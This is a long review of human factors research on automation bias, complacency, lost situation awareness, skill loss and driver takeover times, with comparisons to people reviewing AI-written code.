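In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment comparing people with and without an imperfect aid. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, steering with a joystick while responding to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six other occasions it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted.

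| Occasions | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| Aid announced nothing (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

(The 6.0 follows from the other totals. For the six unannounced events, any response counted as correct.)

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students who had never had an aid. They also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. They still did better overall because the aid helped with the other 88 events. But they would have been better off without it if an error on one of the 12 events where the aid failed did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on one of the other 88.

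On average, the students underestimated the aid, saying it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of .44 for omissions and .66 for commissions. They answered this question after the flights, so they may have been describing what they had done. Researchers have since found automation bias among doctors and caseworkers too, as a later section describes.

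### How often should a person look?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missed failures do not prove complacency. Even a perfectly rational operator will miss some failures unless she watches constantly. To call her complacent, a researcher must work out how often she ought to look and show that she looked less often. Moray later used "sceptical" for someone who looks too often and "eutactic" for someone who looks as often as they should.

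Suppose that each look at an automated pump costs the plant operator one minute of other work. Every minute that a fault goes unnoticed adds 20 minutes of repairs, and faults occur at random, once every 1,000 minutes on average. If she looks every T minutes, a fault waits T/2 minutes on average before she finds it. Her expected cost for each minute on duty is

1/T + (1/1,000) × 20 × T/2 = 1/T + T/100,

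which is lowest when T is 10. In general, the best interval is √(2c/λh), where c is the cost of a look, λ is how often faults occur and h is the harm each does per minute.

Now suppose engineers improve the pump so that it fails once every 4,000 minutes. The best interval between checks doubles to 20 minutes. The average fault now goes unnoticed for 10 minutes instead of 5, and an investigator who saw only this might call her complacent. But her total cost would be 25 per cent higher if she kept checking every 10 minutes than if she checked every 20.

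A similar calculation applies to the reviewer. If a proper check takes five minutes and always finds the fault, and a missed fault takes ten hours to repair, checking is worthwhile when more than about 0.8 per cent of outputs are bad. At the usual rate of 1 per cent, he should check an output if he has the time, but at half that rate he should pass it unchecked. If a missed fault would take 1,000 hours to repair, he should check even when only one output in 10,000 is bad. Judging whether he checks too little therefore requires an estimate of the harm a missed fault would do.

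The 1993 experiment gave participants no figure for how many points of joystick error a missed malfunction was worth, and the instructions told them to concentrate on other tasks. The results show that constant automation reduced detection of malfunctions, but not that participants were wrong to look less.

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention among the tasks and calculated which way was best. The best strategy in their model did not depend on how reliable the automation was, unlike in the pump example. When they applied the model to earlier data, people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than others. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should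 have made them less efficient. Different penalties might have led to a different conclusion.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, used a task with a clearer standard for checking. Twenty-four participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person needed to confirm or refute each diagnosis, so they could count how many of these each participant opened. Participants generally opened too few to verify the diagnosis. This method answers part of the objection because it measures checking directly instead of inferring it from misses. But it doesn't show whether a complete check was worth the effort when the aid was nearly always right.

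Moray and Inagaki were also concerned about blame. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation safety consultancy, quotes their warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The article also says that Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist, proposed replacing the label "complacency" with two questions about whether the person perceived the risk and whether they accepted it. In a 2015 near miss on a British railway, a team walked back along a line that was open to trains. They had done the same before lunch without incident, so they assumed it would be safe again. Asking whether they perceived the risk helps identify that assumption, which training or a rule could correct.

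### Looking without taking in

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. In their account, a person with several tasks shifts attention away from the automated one. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the habit grows stronger. How much attention shifts depends on the automation's reliability and consistency, the workload and the person. MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021) mentions a questionnaire that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed to measure a person's potential for complacency rather than their actual behavior.

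A person can look straight at a reading without paying attention to it, as a driver can look at a cyclist and still pull out in front of them. In 1997 Singh and colleagues moved the automated meters to the centre of the screen, where participants could hardly avoid seeing them. People whose automation had constant reliability still missed more failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. In later experiments by Manzey's group, some people followed a wrong diagnosis even though they had opened every reading they needed to refute it.

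Another possible explanation for the second result is that these people took in the readings but decided that the aid was more likely to be right. The two explanations call for different remedies. A reviewer who looks at the permission code without thinking about it might benefit from having to write down what it does. A reviewer who understands the code but still defers to the AI system needs a reason to trust their own judgment.

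People may also misremember what they saw. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in simulated flights with automation failures. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer's sincere statement that he saw the permission check run first is therefore weak evidence that he saw it.

Simple learning may be enough to produce much of this pattern. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), Farrell and Lewandowsky simulated an operator with a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. The network reproduced the basic complacency effect and the benefit of variable reliability. This suggests that neither effect requires self-satisfaction or excessive trust, although a model that fits known results may still be wrong about how people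 learn.

### Testing the remedies

Skitka tested the most obvious remedy, telling people to check, in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs with the same kind of aid. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction.

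| Training | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Can verify | 3.8 |
| Must verify | 3.3 |
| Must verify, and taught about the two errors | 2.6 |

Teaching students about the errors was the only measure that clearly helped, and it reduced commission errors but not omissions. The "Verify" prompt and the second person made no measurable difference to either error. The training may have helped with only one error because a student checking an instruction knows what to look at, while one who has received no alert must remember to look without a cue.

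Bahner and colleagues warned all participants that a diagnostic aid might fail, but let only half of them see it give wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis in the main session, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. The experiment supports showing new reviewers real examples of an AI system's mistakes. It does not establish how long the benefit lasts, and a reviewer who has seen only one kind of mistake may look only for that kind.

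Another approach is to give the task back to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had people monitor automated engine gauges during three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, some of them took over the gauges for ten minutes. Until then, all the participants had detected few automation failures. After automation resumed, the people who had taken over detected significantly more. Farrell and Lewandowsky's network also reproduced this effect.

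The remedy appears to take little effort. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues switched tasks between manual and automatic control every ten minutes and found no lasting loss of performance when people took over again. Each group had only six people, so the experiment could have missed a small loss. For the reviewer, the nearest equivalent might be to examine some changes before seeing what the AI system has written about them. This would make him practise finding the relevant evidence, but these experiments did not test the remedy on reviews of finished work.

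The evidence on accountability is mixed. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer omission and commission errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues had earlier found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on pilots, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The results may differ because pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter can add little accountability. The researchers found the link with felt accountability only when they looked back through their data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say that they feel accountable. On this evidence, putting a reviewer's name on every approval may do little unless somebody later examines how the reviewer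 reached those decisions.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that practice does not overcome complacency, that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that both occur in experts as well as novices. The experiments by Skitka and by Bahner and colleagues show that some kinds of training can still reduce the errors without eliminating them.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The car was travelling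 at about 45 miles an hour, so it covered roughly 100 metres while she was looking down.

The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement used to predict her path. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, so the operator got an audible alert only 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Uber's system also disabled the carmaker's own automatic emergency braking while it was driving.

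The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. This case meets even Moray and Inagaki's standard for complacency. Hazards on a road develop within seconds, so no plausible weighing of harms and benefits would justify looking away for five seconds at that speed to watch television.

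The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little to prevent complacency. Months earlier, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The operator had a clear duty to watch, but the company had given her a long, monotonous task and rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras it pointed at its operators.

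After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and added a system that monitors the operator's gaze in real time. Skitka's results for pairs give little reason to think the second person alone would help much, although the co-pilots in her study also had to solve multiplication problems. A gaze monitor would probably have caught an operator watching her phone, but it would not detect one who was looking at the road and thinking about something else.

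## Lost awareness under automation, from 1995

Even attentive operators may intervene more slowly or less well if they have only been watching automation control a process, because watching is a poor way to learn what state the process is in. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave reasons to expect it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), more than a decade before anyone measured the loss of awareness directly.

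### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argued that designers often automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator every task they cannot work out how to automate. The operator is then responsible for the hardest part of the job, and the automation has taken away the practice and information needed to do it.

Bainbridge described how operators of automated process plants lose skill and knowledge. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when she takes over. Her knowledge of the process also becomes harder to recall. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never have learned to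 run the process by hand.

An operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation acts on much less information.

A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. If the computer works faster and weighs more information than she can, she can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. The computer may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific in the 1980s. Its autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the crew did not realise how serious the problem was until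 the autopilot could no longer compensate. The jet fell thousands of feet before they regained control.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. She thought the most successful automation might need the largest investment in training, because its operators would have the fewest chances to learn from real faults.

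Her argument covers both skill and awareness, which need different evidence and remedies. Skill is a lasting ability that fades over months or years and returns with practice. Awareness is a picture of the present situation that can go out of date in minutes, though a capable person can rebuild it by looking. A plant operator who still cannot steady the process after a full briefing and with plenty of time lacks skill, while one who needed only the briefing lacked awareness.

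### The 1995 navigation experiment

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the part of the argument about awareness. Participants made navigation decisions for a simulated car journey. There were five levels of automation. At the lowest, people decided alone. At the next three, an expert system (a program that uses stored knowledge to recommend a choice) advised them, acted once they agreed, or acted unless they objected. At the highest, the system decided and acted by itself. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

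People who had worked with full automation had the poorest awareness before the failure and took the longest to decide after it. Those who had worked with intermediate levels of automation lost less awareness. The loss was in comprehension, the second level of awareness. People using automation could report the basic facts about as well as people who decided alone, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the journey.

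Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause of the lost awareness. People probably had not stopped watching, because their knowledge of the facts had not dropped. The displays could not explain the result either, because they showed the same information at every level of automation. The main remaining difference was that some people had worked out the decisions themselves while others had only followed the system's. Memory research makes this explanation plausible, since people tend to remember an answer better when they produce it than when they read it.

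Awareness and decision speed both fell as automation increased, but the experiment does not establish that poor awareness slowed the decisions. People without the expert system had practised deciding alone right up to the failure, so practice may have made them faster. Surprise at the failure, or the switch from following the system to deciding alone, could also have slowed the others. A stronger test would brief half of the automated group on the situation just before the failure. If the briefing removed the delay, poor awareness would be the likely cause.

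Kaber and Endsley call someone who observes what another person or a computer does, and then accepts or rejects it, a "passive information processor". They consider people badly suited to this role, which closely resembles the role of the reviewer of AI-written code. If passive processing is the problem, the reviewer might do better to sketch how he would keep invoices private before he opens the AI system's version. The experiment did not test this remedy, and sketching would leave him less time to review other changes.

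### Which functions to automate

The 1995 results suggested that a designer could keep people involved by automating only part of a job. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) looked for the parts that could be automated with the least harm. They divided control into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They then defined ten levels of automation, from manual control to full automation, by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both.

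Thirty students took part. Kaber and Endsley's 1997 paper appears to describe the same experiment. Coloured boxes of various sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. Students earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for each one that reached the centre. There were too many to eliminate them all, so students had to plan which to tackle first. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation stopped three times without warning and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen to ask SAGAT questions.

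Students performed best when they made the choices and the computer carried them out. But they recovered less well from a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Automating the selection of options reduced workload and improved awareness, but raised performance only slightly. Performance was worst when the person and computer generated options together rather than either doing so alone.

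The gain in awareness is hard to reconcile with the 1995 result, in which people who handed decisions to an expert system understood less. The results may differ because the students were very busy, so a computer that chose for them freed attention for the rest of the screen. The evidence is also thin, because thirty students did two trials of each type, which gives 60 trials per type, or an average of six for each of the ten levels.

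Another experiment with 30 people, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, also found that performance was best when people planned and chose while the computer carried out the work. It also varied how much of the session people spent in manual control, which strongly affected workload but had little effect on awareness. Returning a task to a person for a while may therefore help them notice failures, as it did in the engine-gauge experiment of 1996, without improving their understanding of the situation.

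These results would favour giving the reviewer an AI system that writes code to his design over one that also chooses the design. He would then already know that the permission check must come before the cache. But he would have to make far more decisions for each change, which would remove much of the reason for using the system.

### The trade-off between routine and failure

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments to find out what people gain and lose as automation increases. To compare different systems, such as an aid for air traffic controllers and one for a chemical plant, they divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. One system had a higher degree of automation than another if it did more of the work within a stage or also covered a later stage.

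A hospital system that alerts a doctor to abnormal symptoms works at the first stage. One that also offers a diagnosis works at the second, and one that recommends a treatment works at the third. An automatic pump that delivers the drug works at the fourth. The method cannot compare a system that does a lot at an early stage with one that does a little at a later stage, but none of the 18 experiments required that comparison.

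For each experiment, Onnasch and her co-authors ranked the systems by degree of automation and then ranked the results, counting results that did not differ significantly as ties. A rank correlation then measured how consistently the results rose or fell with automation, from +1 (always rose) through 0 (no trend) to −1 (always fell).

| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
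| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to leave people worse off when it stopped. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

The correlations show the direction of each trend but give little information about its size. Only nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and five of them found a decline. The awareness figure also combines experiments that asked people questions with others that counted errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness. Using such errors to show that lost awareness causes poor performance would be circular, as Flach had warned.

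The analysis also reported a turning point between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses an action. Six experiments compared systems on either side of this boundary, but only two, both from Manzey's group in Berlin, measured performance after a breakdown. The average correlation with that performance was −0.90. The explanation resembles that of Endsley and Kiris. A person who still has to choose must think through the situation, while one who receives a recommendation can skip this step. The turning point is a reasonable hypothesis with little evidence. The 1999 experiment is also a reason for caution, because automating the choice improved awareness.

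Even if the trade-off were well established, a designer could not use it alone to decide how much to automate. Suppose one aid diagnoses disturbances for the plant operator, who then corrects each in 5 minutes. A second aid also corrects them, in 2 minutes. When the aid fails, she needs 10 minutes with the first and 40 with the second. The second aid saves 3 minutes each time it works and adds 30 minutes each time it fails, so it saves time overall if it fails in fewer than about 9 per cent of disturbances. If a minute of delay after a failure does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary minute, the second aid is better only if it fails less than about once in 1,000 disturbances. These figures are invented, but a designer who prefers either aid has to make assumptions about all of these quantities.

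### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Most of the 18 experiments tested students on simple tasks. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results applied to professionals running complex systems. In a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they reviewed some of the automation studies that the Halden Reactor Project in Norway had been running in realistic simulators since the 1990s.

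Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed crews carrying out procedures with different degrees of computer support in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator. The crews' awareness scores rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The study found neither the expected fall in workload nor a decline in how well crews handled failures. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying findings from simple tasks to complex work.

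Four researchers replied, three of whom had worked on the 2014 analysis. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, argued that the study had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or gives wrong guidance. The automation in the study guided crews through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system. In the failure scenario, a valve in the plant did not close, but the guidance system kept working. More help from a working aid could well improve how crews handle a plant fault.

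Wickens and colleagues also objected to the awareness measure, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between doing routine work and handling failures. Crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more weight. Each condition had eight crews, which may have been too few to reveal a difference in how they handled the failure.

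The objection about what failed is the most serious, because it means the two sides studied different events. Similarly, evidence that a working code checker helps the reviewer find ordinary bugs does not show what he will do when the checker wrongly reports that the code is safe. The small number of crews is a weaker objection, because it could explain why the study found no decline but not why awareness scores rose.

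Even after the reply, the lumberjack effect has little support from realistic studies. Jamieson and Skraaning have argued elsewhere that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should build principles from studies of real work rather than deduce them from laboratory tasks. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, also found benefits in a complex control setting, railway signalling. Workload fell as automation increased, during both normal running and disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. However, a disruption is again a problem in the railway being controlled, not necessarily a failure of the automation. In 2024 the two sides were still arguing about what should count as an automation failure.

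In a decisive study, licensed crews would work in a realistic simulator with at least two degrees of automation, one that analyses information and one that also chooses actions. Researchers would measure the crews' routine performance and ask them about the current state of the plant. Then, without warning, the automated aid would omit a step or recommend a wrong one. In a separate scenario, the plant would fail while the aid worked, so the researchers could compare the two kinds of failure.

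Such a study would need many crews because each could provide only one result of the most important kind, its response the first time the aid surprises it. People behave differently after they have seen a failure, as the pilots in the earlier chapter on attention showed. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 26 crews for each degree of automation to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a large difference (0.8 standard deviations), and 64 for a medium one (0.5). Few countries could spare that many licensed crews.

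### Skill loss and the colonoscopy studies

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether automation erodes skill. Some of the first evidence from ordinary work comes from hospitals that use AI in colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

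Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the system arrived and 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were highly experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

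If AI caused the drop, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because the doctors averaged more than 27 years of experience and still did almost half of the later examinations without AI. A change in how they searched is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the system become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less when AI helped them find growths. This would be closer to the complacency discussed in the previous chapter than to the fading skill that Bainbridge described, although the study is widely cited as evidence of "deskilling".

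AI may also have had little to do with the fall in the detection rate. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture. Examinations with AI in the same months had a detection rate of 25.3 per cent, also below the earlier 28.4 per cent, although the difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, AI had raised the rate by about 8 percentage points on average. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues propose another explanation, that AI had also made doctors in the trials' comparison groups worse at finding adenomas, so the trials exaggerated its benefit.

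A longer study in Japan found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it, matched for patients' characteristics. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and those who started with low rates did not change significantly. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called the result reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also wrongly stated that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, as that study included only experienced ones.

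The Japanese researchers themselves wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and method for definite conclusions. Doctors in both hospital studies kept doing some work without AI throughout, so neither study can show what would happen to people who always had it, or to trainees who had never worked without it.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be reallocating skill rather than losing it. If AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They considered this safe only if hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. They recommended having doctors work regular periods without AI and measuring performance separately with and without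 it. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

An organisation can use a similar comparison to find out what its code reviewers lack. It could occasionally give a reviewer a change with a planted fault, along with a full explanation of the system and as much time as he wants, but no AI summary or automated checker. If he misses faults that he used to catch under these conditions, his skill has probably declined and he needs practice. If he catches them but misses similar ones in his ordinary queue, the organisation should look at what he knows about each change when he opens it and how long he has to read it.

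## Building a first picture after a handover or takeover, from the 2000s

A reviewer who opens a change usually starts with no picture of it, and how he builds one determines what he checks first. The same is true of a driver who has to take over from an automated car, or a doctor starting a night shift. Driving researchers have measured this initial situation awareness most closely, because makers of cars that drive themselves for part of a journey need to know how early to warn the driver. Hospitals and air traffic control have focused on what the person leaving should tell the person arriving.

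### From layout to speed

People take in the gist of a scene almost at once. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites a 1988 experiment in which radiologists saw an X-ray image for a quarter of a second. They detected 70 per cent of obvious cancers and 30 per cent of subtle ones, compared with 98 and 74 per cent when they had no time limit.

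Traffic takes longer to grasp because it surrounds the driver and keeps moving. Lu and colleagues showed 34 people, aged 20 to 31 and mostly men, 24 animated clips of motorway traffic, seen from the driver's seat of a car in the middle lane. Four or six other cars appeared through the windscreen or in the mirrors. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and came in random order. After each clip, participants placed cars on a view from above to show where they had been at the end, and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster or moving at the same speed. Two groups saw clips that ended at the same moment but started at different times, so the researchers could compare short and long looks at the same scene.

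| What participants had to reproduce | Viewing time after which they stopped clearly improving |
|---|---|
| How far to the left or right the cars were | 3 seconds |
| How many cars there were | About 7 seconds |
| Where each car was | About 12 seconds |
| How fast each car was going, relative to their own | Still improving at 20 seconds |

The eye-tracking data, usable for 21 participants, fit this order. In the first few seconds, people looked about equally at the road and the mirrors. Later they looked at the mirrors less often and mainly watched the road ahead. Lu and colleagues concluded that people first establish the layout and then attend to individual cars.

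Speed comes last because a snapshot doesn't show it. The viewer has to find a car, remember where it was and notice that it has moved. In these clips the cars' speeds differed in steps of 1.25 metres a second. A car one step faster than the participant's gains less than 4 metres in three seconds, less than the length of most cars, but 25 metres in 20 seconds. Larger differences would be visible sooner, so 20 seconds is not a fixed limit of human perception.

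The other times are also approximate. With data from only 32 people, the researchers could have missed small gains after 7 or 12 seconds. Real drivers may also need longer than these participants, who had nothing else to do, knew what they would have to reproduce and saw no car change lanes. The task mostly tested perception, the first level of awareness, because participants did not have to work out which cars mattered. Relative speed comes closest to the third level, projection, because a driver needs it to predict where a car will be.

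How ready people felt was a poor indicator of what they knew. Participants who felt they had too little time were not noticeably worse than other participants at placing the cars. In a pilot test, seven people pressed a key once they felt able to take over safely, generally within 12 seconds. In the main experiment, speed judgements were still improving at 12 seconds.

A reviewer understands a change to a program in roughly this order too. He can quickly see which parts of the system it touches, and then read individual lines. Working out what will happen when customers use the program takes longest, because he has to trace it step by step, and he may feel ready to decide before he has started to.

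### Why hands return before understanding

Drivers act long before they have looked for 12 or 20 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on taking over from automated cars and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. The average usually cited, 2.72 seconds, comes from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. The averages of the individual studies in it ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At the speed in the 2017 clips, a car travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 560 metres in 20.

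Grasping the wheel is partly a reflex. Liang and colleagues report that the time people take to become physically ready varies little across situations. The alarm alone can start the movement, but to understand the situation the driver has to gather information one glance at a time.

In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath measured these stages separately in a driving simulator with 60 people aged 20 to 76. Some read articles or played Tetris on a tablet until the car asked them to take over.

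| Reaction | Time by which 90% of highly distracted drivers had reacted |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 seconds |
| Looked at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

These times are longer than 2.72 seconds partly because they cover 90% of drivers. A minority of people take far longer than average to take over, so a designer who allows only for the average will give many drivers too little time. Kuehn and colleagues also gave a warning at the same moment to people who had been driving manually. They checked the mirror and speedometer up to five seconds sooner, so ordinary driving habits don't fully explain the delay.

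The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports on 97 people who ate, drank, read, did puzzles or used a phone in simulated self-driving cars. Average takeover times ranged from about 3 seconds for people with nothing else to do to about 5 seconds for those playing a game on a handheld phone. The rules for the first self-driving system approved in Britain, which keeps a car in its lane, allow 10 seconds, and many participants were well within that. But they rarely looked in the mirrors, and at one of the two test sites only 12 per cent of those playing the phone game fully stopped and put the phone away.

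Skipping the mirrors was less dangerous in these scenarios because they called for a change of speed rather than of lane. The instruction to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so" may also have encouraged participants to hurry. The report suggests that the car's display should give clearer details about the request, because participants seemed unsure where to find them.

The same gap between acting and understanding could mislead a company that judges its reviewers by how soon they respond to a request.

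### How much time to allow

A time budget is the time between the car's request for the driver to take over and the point where the automation can no longer handle the situation. Budgets that are too short clearly impair drivers' performance. Lu and colleagues cite a simulator experiment from 2015 in which few drivers got past a hazard safely with two seconds' warning, while those with five or eight seconds did considerably better. In another, from 2016, drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a possible hidden pedestrian as accurately as people who had been driving all along.

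Many researchers use a time budget of seven seconds, but the budgets recommended in the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate range from 5 to 15 seconds, and the studies differ in their drivers, traffic and standards of success. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car should predict how long the particular driver will take in the current situation, then add a buffer. In the studies they could use, the average takeover time, measured to the driver's first deliberate movement, was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds, so drivers made that movement in less than a third of the recommended time.

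Liang and colleagues also propose that results follow an upside-down U, improving as the time budget grows and worsening once it is longer than necessary. The evidence for the decline is much weaker. They drew the curve as a general idea and did not fit it to data. Beyond the peak, they expect safety to stay high and mainly efficiency and the driver's experience to suffer. Their main safety concern is that a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Some people also prefer a long budget, such as the older drivers in one study they cite, who preferred 45 seconds to 15.

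A reviewer seldom has only seconds to respond, but he can get a request too early. If an AI system requests approval for a plan before working out how to store invoices, he has nothing to check yet. After several such requests, he may start approving them without reading them.

### What a hazard does to the picture

When people cannot remember everything in a scene, they tend to remember what threatens them. Leo Gugerty showed this in 1997 with a task that Lu and colleagues later adapted. His participants watched traffic for 18 to 35 seconds and then marked where the other cars were. They did worse as the number of cars rose from three to eight, but when there were many cars, they remembered the most hazardous ones best. People who could control their own car remembered hazardous cars better than those who only watched.

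Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over!*, tested whether a hazard also improves people's picture of the whole scene. Thirty-two people watched clips like those in the 2017 study, but in some clips the car ahead in the participant's lane braked to a stop. After each clip, participants chose to steer left, steer right, only brake or do nothing, and then rebuilt the scene as viewed from above.

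Participants rated the hazard clips as far more dangerous, and their pupils widened, but they rebuilt these scenes about as accurately as those without a hazard. A hazard made them place the cars less accurately only in the one-second clips. At the end of those clips, 10 per cent of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror when there was a hazard, compared with 48 per cent when there was none. The researchers compared this to the weapon focus effect, in which a witness looks at a gun and takes in less of everything else.

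This is consistent with Gugerty's result, because he compared cars within a scene, while the 2020 experiment compared whole scenes. A hazard may change which cars people remember without changing how much they remember in total. When time is very short, a hazard can also stop them from looking elsewhere.

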